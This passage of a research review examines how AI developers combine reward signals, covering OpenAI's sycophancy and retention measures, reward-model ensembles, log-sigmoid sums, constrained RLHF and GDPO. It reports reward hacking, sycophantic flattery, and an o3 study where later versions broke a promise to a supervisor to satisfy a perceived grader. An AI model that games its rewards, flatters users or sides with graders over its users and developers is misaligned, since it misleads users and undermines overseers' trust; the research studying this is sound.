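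Return visits are weaker evidence than this suggests. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran a monthlong study of 981 people and found that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more, but their heavy use would count as success on a retention measure either way.

Commercial pressure also increased. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described a public commitment to optimize responses for user benefit, not revenue.

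The goal doesn't strictly conflict with the commitment, which concerns how OpenAI optimizes responses rather than what the company wants to achieve. But if OpenAI chooses between versions of a model partly by how many users return, a usage goal can affect the model's behavior even when no reward includes retention.

OpenAI later used feedback in a way that looks safer. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update to ChatGPT's models, describes a test built from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. A grading model with web access checks the new answers, so users' taste for agreement has little influence on the score. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the update's two models, made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than an earlier model, both on this test and on two others.

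In the same update, Sol scored 0.901 for safety in simulated conversations about self-harm, a statistically significant decline from the previous model's 0.967. OpenAI launched it after online tests showed no increase in undesirable responses on this subject. As in April 2025, the company relied on favorable online results despite a worse result on another test. But this time the online tests measured how often the model gave undesirable responses, which is much better evidence of safety than user approval.

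### Sycophancy in later models

By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than the GPT-4o version it replaced. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI used sycophancy scores both to train the model and to evaluate it. The system card doesn't say whether the same grader produced both sets of scores. If it did, some of the gain could come from answers that flatter in ways the grader misses, which would repeat the April mistake on a smaller scale.

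Tests by others also suggest that recent commercial models resist pressure fairly well. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often 17 models reversed their stance, and found rates from 5.3% for Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 12% for OpenAI's GPT models as a group. Models with higher scores on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better, were less sycophantic. So people comparing different models don't always favor the more sycophantic one. The better-liked models are also more capable, though, and a model can hold to its stance while still flattering the user.

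*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through the stages of training and disputes the usual focus on human preferences. One of its tests measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects with increasingly forceful arguments. Preferences may not explain sycophancy in general, but they could still explain much of what changed in April 2025, because OpenAI released the two versions of GPT-4o only about a month apart.

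OpenAI has continued to adjust ChatGPT's tone. In 2026 it reduced "teaser-style" phrasing in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*. Such phrasing resembles clickbait, and rewarding continued conversation could produce it, but so could other things. In August OpenAI announced a retuned model in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), saying that it corrects users when merely agreeing would not help them. Some users still complained of flattery that September, although a reporter's five tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* gave a different impression.

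Benchmark scores may not match what these users see, because most researchers test models through the APIs that developers use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared APIs with chat interfaces for four companies' models, including ChatGPT-5.3. Its tests included presenting the same personal dispute from each side, to see whether a model's moral judgment depended on who was asking. The results differed between the API and the chat interface.

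OpenAI's measurement of real GPT-5 traffic avoided this problem. In March 2026 the company also introduced tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). But the August 2026 system card has no separate sycophancy evaluation, so readers can't use it to check whether the gains reported for GPT-5 have lasted.

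## Experiments on rules for combining reward models

Meta and OpenAI both changed several things at once in live products, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from how they combined their signals. Researchers have tested combination rules more directly, mostly on small language models. The reward models in these experiments usually learned from annotators' judgments rather than user behavior, but the arithmetic for combining their scores is the same.

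Suppose a helpfulness model and a safety model each score two answers, and zero means just acceptable. Answer A scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for safety. Answer B scores 1 for both. Four rules give these totals:

| Rule | Formula | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | r_1 + r_2 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum | min(r_1, r_2) | −3 | 1 |
| Uncertainty penalty | average − 0.5 × variance | −7 | 1 |
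| Log-sigmoid sum | log σ(r_1) + log σ(r_2) | −3.06 | −0.63 |

Here σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^−r), which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The plain sum gives the two answers equal scores because A's helpfulness offsets its poor safety, while the other three rules score B higher. Researchers first tested the minimum and the uncertainty penalty on a different problem, where several reward models are all meant to measure the same thing.

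### Averages, minimums and uncertainty penalties

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained an ensemble, a group of models that do the same job, of five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of each model's final layer and the order of its training data. The researchers then combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

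Suppose four of the models give a bad answer a score of 1 and the fifth wrongly gives it 6, while all five give a better answer 1.5. The bad answer has the higher average, 2 to 1.5, but the better answer has the higher minimum, 1.5 to 1. The better answer also scores higher under the uncertainty penalty. With a weight of 0.5, the bad answer's variance of 4 lowers its score from 2 to 0.

The minimum has the opposite weakness, because one low score can make a good answer lose. If four models score an answer 5 and the fifth scores it 0, its minimum is 0, so it loses to the answer that scored 1.5. With the uncertainty penalty, it scores 4 − 2 = 2 and wins.

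Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the models in the ensembles had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

The first experiment tested best-of-n selection, where the language model writes n answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by as much as 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. Overoptimization did not occur with the minimum or the uncertainty penalty, but it did with averaged scores when the labels were noisy.

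Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum or penalizing uncertainty reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty for drift (strength 0.01). A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final score.

These are good results, but the setup favored ensembles. The researchers reversed labels at random, whereas real annotators tend to make the same mistakes. Gold-model experiments also leave out biases in human labels, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If annotators like flattery, all five models may give a flattering answer a score of 6. The average and the minimum are then both 6, and the variance penalty is zero.

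### Why ensembles reduce reward hacking without ending it

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on real human judgments and reached a more negative conclusion. They also varied how much the ensemble members differed. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every language model into five reward models, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for each combination of size and task.

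The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. Training a language model on one of the reward models made the others disagree more. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will behave as a training target.

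The researchers then compared ensembles of five. This table shows how often summaries chosen by the largest reward models beat those of the starting model, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five, different final training only | 87.3% |
| Average of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining removed about a third of the losses, while varying the final training removed about a seventh. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model that was not trained on those comparisons detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

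All the ensembles still had errors that their members shared:

- When the researchers trained for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human comparison data to roughly 50%.
- When they trained for the quality of Reddit summaries, the summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post.
- When they trained news summaries for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out more numbers.

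Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. Members of an ensemble disagree about borderline cases near their training data, but far from those data they may all extend the same mistaken pattern, and their agreement then looks like confidence.

The researchers found that taking the minimum worked worse overall than the other rules, although it did slightly better than the average with small models on Reddit summaries. This partly conflicts with Coste and colleagues, who got good results from it. Random label errors may explain some of the difference, since taking the minimum helps most when at least one model avoids the error.

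The minimum also depends on where each model's scores are centered, which is arbitrary because the scores have no natural zero. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', the minimum will always be that model's score, and the other four will have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training to keep scores near zero. An average doesn't need this correction because a constant shift doesn't change how it ranks responses.

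These experiments suggest that training five models to predict thumbs-up would mostly reduce noise, as averaging clicks and comments does in the first section's linear model. Adding a signal that users give for a different reason is more likely to help than adding another model of the same signal.

### What followed ensembles

Much of the later work tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes replacing three full models with one reward model that has three small output layers, or heads. This design reduced overoptimization compared with an ordinary single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other approaches, including ensembles whose members differ only in small added components, averaging the parameters of several reward models, and models that route each answer to specialized parts. Sharing most of a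 model saves computation, but the results on pretraining suggest that it makes shared errors more likely.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents an alternative that needs only one reward model. The researchers use the language model to find high-scoring answers, then train the reward model to lower those scores while still fitting the human comparisons. This targets the answers that optimization would find, whereas an ensemble helps only where its members disagree. But the method can't correct errors in the comparisons, because the reward model must still fit them.

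By 2026, ensembles had become a standard comparison for newer methods. Liu and colleagues compared their robust optimization method, described in the first section, with the average of five reward models that differed only in their final training. This is the weaker of the two ensembles Eisenstein and colleagues tested, so it is fairly easy to beat.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly updated a reward model during training. Each update brought it back into line with expert judgments, but the language model overoptimized it again within 200 steps. A version trained on more than scores alone held up better. Before using a reward model, the researchers suggest measuring how well its scores agree with expert scores among answers to the same prompt. This check is also sensible for reward models trained on user signals,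 since one that only predicts which topics get hearts would do badly on it.

### Log-sigmoid sums

Helpfulness and safety models should sometimes disagree, so treating their disagreement as uncertainty makes little sense. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead ask how likely an answer is to be good in every respect. They call an answer good on one measure if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the usual model of human comparisons, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score. They transform each reward and add up the results:

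total = log σ(r_1 − r_1,ref) + log σ(r_2 − r_2,ref) + …

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. If both references score zero, answer A has a 99.3% chance of being helpful enough and a 4.7% chance of being safe enough, so it has about a 4.7% chance of being both. Answer B has a 73.1% chance of each, or 53.4% for both. If A and B start out equally likely and the drift penalty has strength 1, training makes B about 11 times as likely as A, while training with the plain sum keeps them equally likely.

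The transformation makes a very bad score hard to offset because raising an already high score adds almost nothing to the total. Raising A's helpfulness from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004, while raising its safety from −3 to −2 adds 0.92. A's total can't rise above −3.05 unless its safety improves, however helpful it becomes.

The log-sigmoid sum is less strict than a minimum because a high score can make up for a mediocre one, though not for a terrible one. Suppose a third answer scores 10 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. The minimum gives B the higher score, 1 to 0.2, but the log-sigmoid sum puts the third answer slightly ahead, −0.60 to −0.63.

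The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They compared their rule, the log-sigmoid sum, with the best of nine weighted sums of the original rewards. An answer counted as a success if a larger reward model rated it above the starting model's median answer on both measures. The log-sigmoid sum did better at every distance from the starting model. Near the starting model, where there was little reward hacking, the gain seems to have come from requiring both qualities. Farther away, reward hacking affected the weighted sum much more, and the gap widened.

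In separate tests with one reward at a time, models trained on the original helpfulness reward overused lists, and models trained on the original harmlessness reward kept telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. The transformation also made both habits less common, probably because they no longer raised the reward once an answer was good enough.

The log-sigmoid needs a good reference. It did worse than the original reward when the researchers used zero for every prompt. For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores on each prompt. For harmlessness alone, they based the reference on variations of "I can't answer that." When combining the two, they used the median for best-of-n selection and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning.

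The references now play the role that the weights did. If the helpfulness reference in the example rises from 0 to 5, A's adjusted scores become 0 and −3, and B's become −4 and 1. The log-sigmoid sums are then about −3.74 for A and −4.33 for B, so A now ranks higher. A also ranks higher under the minimum. A developer who sets the helpfulness reference too high can therefore cause the rule to select the answer it was supposed to reject.

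Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that, for a given answer, people's judgments of one quality are independent of their judgments of the other. This seems doubtful for many user signals. Suppose flattery raises the predicted chance that an answer is good from 50% to 80% on both hearts and thumbs-up. Multiplying counts this shared error twice, so the flattering answer's predicted chance of being good on both rises from 25% to 64%, a factor of 2.56, compared with 1.6 on either signal alone.

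Rare reactions cause another difficulty for Wang and colleagues' method, which scores a yes-or-no label by the logarithm of its predicted probability, with no reference answer. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages got a heart. Doubling the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2% adds log 2 to the total, which exactly offsets a fall in the chance of being helpful from 90% to 45%. At such low probabilities, the rule never stops rewarding further gains. A developer would need, for example, to compare each answer's predicted chance of a heart with the usual rate for that kind of prompt, and stop rewarding improvements beyond some level.

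Some recent systems give a reward only when an answer meets every condition. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward equal to the minimum of three checks on format, length and diversity. Each check gives 0 or 1, so an answer gets the reward only if it passes all three. This avoids the problem of different scales, but gives no credit for passing two checks. If a model has an independent 50% chance of passing each check, only one answer in eight passes all three on average. In a group of eight answers, there is about a 34% chance that none does, in which case the group provides no training signal for a method that compares answers within it.

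### Constraints that stop at a target

A log-sigmoid gradually stops rewarding increases in a measure that is already high. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried stopping the reward for increases at a specific point. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its reply matched the wording of a real reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question.

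They scored the replies by averaging other measures of language quality and diversity. As training raised either reward, this evaluation score first rose and then fell. They call the reward level where the score peaked that reward's proxy point, because beyond it a higher reward no longer indicates better quality.

Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point and stay there. Training maximizes

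−KL + μ_1 × (V_1 − θ_1) + μ_2 × (V_2 − θ_2),

where V_1 and V_2 are the average rewards, θ_1 and θ_2 are their targets, and the weights μ_1 and μ_2 keep changing. If a reward is below its target, its weight rises. If it goes above, its weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. YouTube's recommender also adjusts its weights to satisfy constraints, but those set minimums for secondary objectives, with no upper limit.

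This method achieved a higher final evaluation score than a fixed weighted sum, even though the researchers had tried ten settings for the sum. It was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low sped up early progress but worsened the final result. Setting them 10% too high also hurt, because the model went past the point where the rewards were useful.

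The right target for one reward depends on the other when the two are correlated. Suppose quality, for two rewards a and b, equals

a + b − a²/2 − b²/2 − ab/2.

The last term represents a fault that the two rewards partly share. If b stays at 0, quality peaks at 0.5 when a is 1, and likewise for b if a stays at 0. A developer who tests the rewards separately would therefore set both targets at 1, which gives a quality of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, no better than using one reward alone. Setting both targets at two thirds gives the highest quality, about 0.67.

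Moskovitz and colleagues found this kind of shift. The best combination of targets differed from the two separate proxy points, and using it led to better replies. Adding a new signal may therefore require lower targets for the old ones. A company can easily miss this if it tests each change separately, as OpenAI did before combining its changes in April 2025.

The main drawback is that finding the targets requires some access to the true measure of quality. The researchers used ten training runs to find them. They also tested a search that adjusted the targets during a single run, which saved a lot of computation but sometimes settled on a combination that wasn't the best. For a chatbot, each check of true quality might require new ratings from people who had no part in producing the reward. The experiment also used only two rewards and a model that is very small by current standards.

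Later researchers have mostly used the method for comparison. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one learned reward model. The researchers used a gold model to estimate the point of overoptimization several times and kept the most cautious estimate. Because this version has only one reward model, it doesn't test what happens when several measures share errors.

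### Normalizing rewards before adding them

Even a plain weighted sum can behave unexpectedly because of how training handles the total. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the language model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

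Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed in *GDPO* that normalizing rewards within a group erases information when developers add the rewards first. Suppose each group has two answers, and each answer can earn two rewards worth 0 or 1. In one group, the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, the first answer again earns neither but the second earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2. After normalization, both groups give −0.71 and +0.71, so the model gets the same training signal for satisfying both goals as for satisfying one.

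Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. The first group still gives −0.71 and +0.71, but the second gives −1.41 and +1.41. A final step rescales the totals across the whole training batch so adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

The researchers first tested GDPO by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools. Compared with GRPO, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. A simpler fix, which left out the division by the standard deviation, also distinguished the two groups above, but none of the resulting model's answers had the correct format.

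Normalizing each reward separately also stops one from dominating just because it varies more, as watch time did in Kuaishou's summed reward. *Decomposer* (2026), which describes a model that converts music into programs, uses GDPO for this reason.

But GDPO discards the size of the differences too. Normalization turns two answers' safety scores of 0.981 and 0.983 into −0.71 and +0.71, the same values it would give for scores of 0 and 1. A difference that is mostly noise then counts as much as a serious safety failure. This could be a problem for rare user reactions, because a heart model may give nearly the same probability to every answer in a group. GDPO doesn't choose between answers A and B from the start of this section either. Each answer wins on one measure and loses on the other, so its two normalized scores cancel to zero.

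### Changing a weight or making a reward conditional

Liu and colleagues also studied the conflict between correctness and brevity in math answers. The length reward was 1 if an answer stayed within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 training steps, the model learned to write short answers, and its accuracy initially fell.

Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly made the model write more long answers. One plausible reason is that brevity was much easier to learn than correctness, so even a smaller reward was enough to teach it.

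The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on the AIME, a difficult high-school math competition:

| Training | Correct | Longer than 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

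Only the last version, which combined GDPO with the conditional reward, was more accurate than the original model, and it also wrote far fewer long answers. GDPO alone and GRPO with the conditional reward were both less accurate than the original.

This is encouraging for the Meta researchers' proposal to reward hearts only when an answer is helpful. But a program can check whether a math answer is correct, while a reward model can only estimate helpfulness.

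### Training one reward model on several kinds of judgment

Developers can also combine information earlier, when they train the reward model. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of data: comparisons showing which of two answers people preferred, and separate ratings for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Comparisons are easier to collect, but ratings show in more detail what makes an answer good.

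The researchers first trained a separate reward model on each dataset and averaged the models' scores. They tested this average on prompts from a different source than the training data, where reward models often do badly. In reinforcement learning, the average worked better than two earlier methods for preventing reward hacking, including one that separates quality from length. In best-of-n selection, it did worse than the preference model alone. The ratings model had less data and was weaker, so it lowered the quality of the combined score.

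They then trained one model with two heads, one for preferences and one for ratings, which use the same internal features. The training loss is the sum of the preference error and the rating error, so both datasets shape those features. This model beat all the alternatives in both tests. The preference head alone did about as well as the average of both heads, which suggests the ratings had already improved the features it used.

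A chatbot developer could train one model to predict both hearts and expert ratings of accuracy, much as YouTube's ranker shares features between tasks. Sharing features could also spread an error from one signal to the other, though. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average rating. But they assume that preferences and ratings are positively correlated overall, and a good average can still include one very bad rating. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors that preferences and ratings share.

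### Could more signals create a new shared error?

All these rules assume that each signal's errors come from the people or models that produce it. Training could also create an error that affects every signal if a language model learns to predict what its grader will score highly. A grader is any automated process that scores the model's output, including a reward model. Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior.

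In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

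| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version was much more sensitive to the grader's perceived preferences. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader over users or developers on style, though the strength of this trend varied between tests.

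*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect more of this. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. If a developer spreads 1,000 training updates over 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets about 10 useful updates, while working out what the grader rewards could benefit from all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, a post about a related toy model, describes a similar tradeoff in which reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough.

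Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues tested a mixture of behavioral signals such as hearts, replies and return visits. Adding signals doesn't necessarily make training more varied in this theory's sense. Scoring the same answers for hearts and helpfulness adds a second reward to the same task. Giving each reward its own prompts, as Meta did, is closer to adding new tasks, so the prediction may be more relevant there. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but, in ordinary conversation, rely on habits that please users.

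*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a more general mechanism that does apply to mixed signals. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to predict how training changes a model's traits. In a simple simulation, a trait the reward didn't measure became more common if it was positively correlated with what the reward did measure, and less common if negatively correlated. A trait that never appeared in the model's behavior couldn't spread.

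A trait's covariance with a weighted sum of signals is the weighted sum of its covariances with each signal. Suppose flattery has a covariance of +0.3 with predicted thumbs-up and −0.1 with a correctness score. With weights of one half each, its covariance with the sum is 0.15 − 0.05 = +0.10, so training initially makes the model more flattering. With weights of one quarter on thumbs-up and three quarters on correctness, the two contributions cancel, as in the first section's linear model. Developers can estimate these covariances from a batch of scored answers before training.

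Reward-seeking would be harder to cancel. If a model uses what it knows about each grader to raise every score, reward-seeking covaries positively with every signal, and no set of positive weights brings the total to zero. It can also be impossible to see in the answers, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave alike whenever the grader and developers agree. Researchers could use the method of Højmark and colleagues to test whether combining signals increases reward-seeking. They could train one copy of a chatbot on a single user signal and another on several, using the same prompts and amount of computation, and then measure how strongly each responds to beliefs about its grader.
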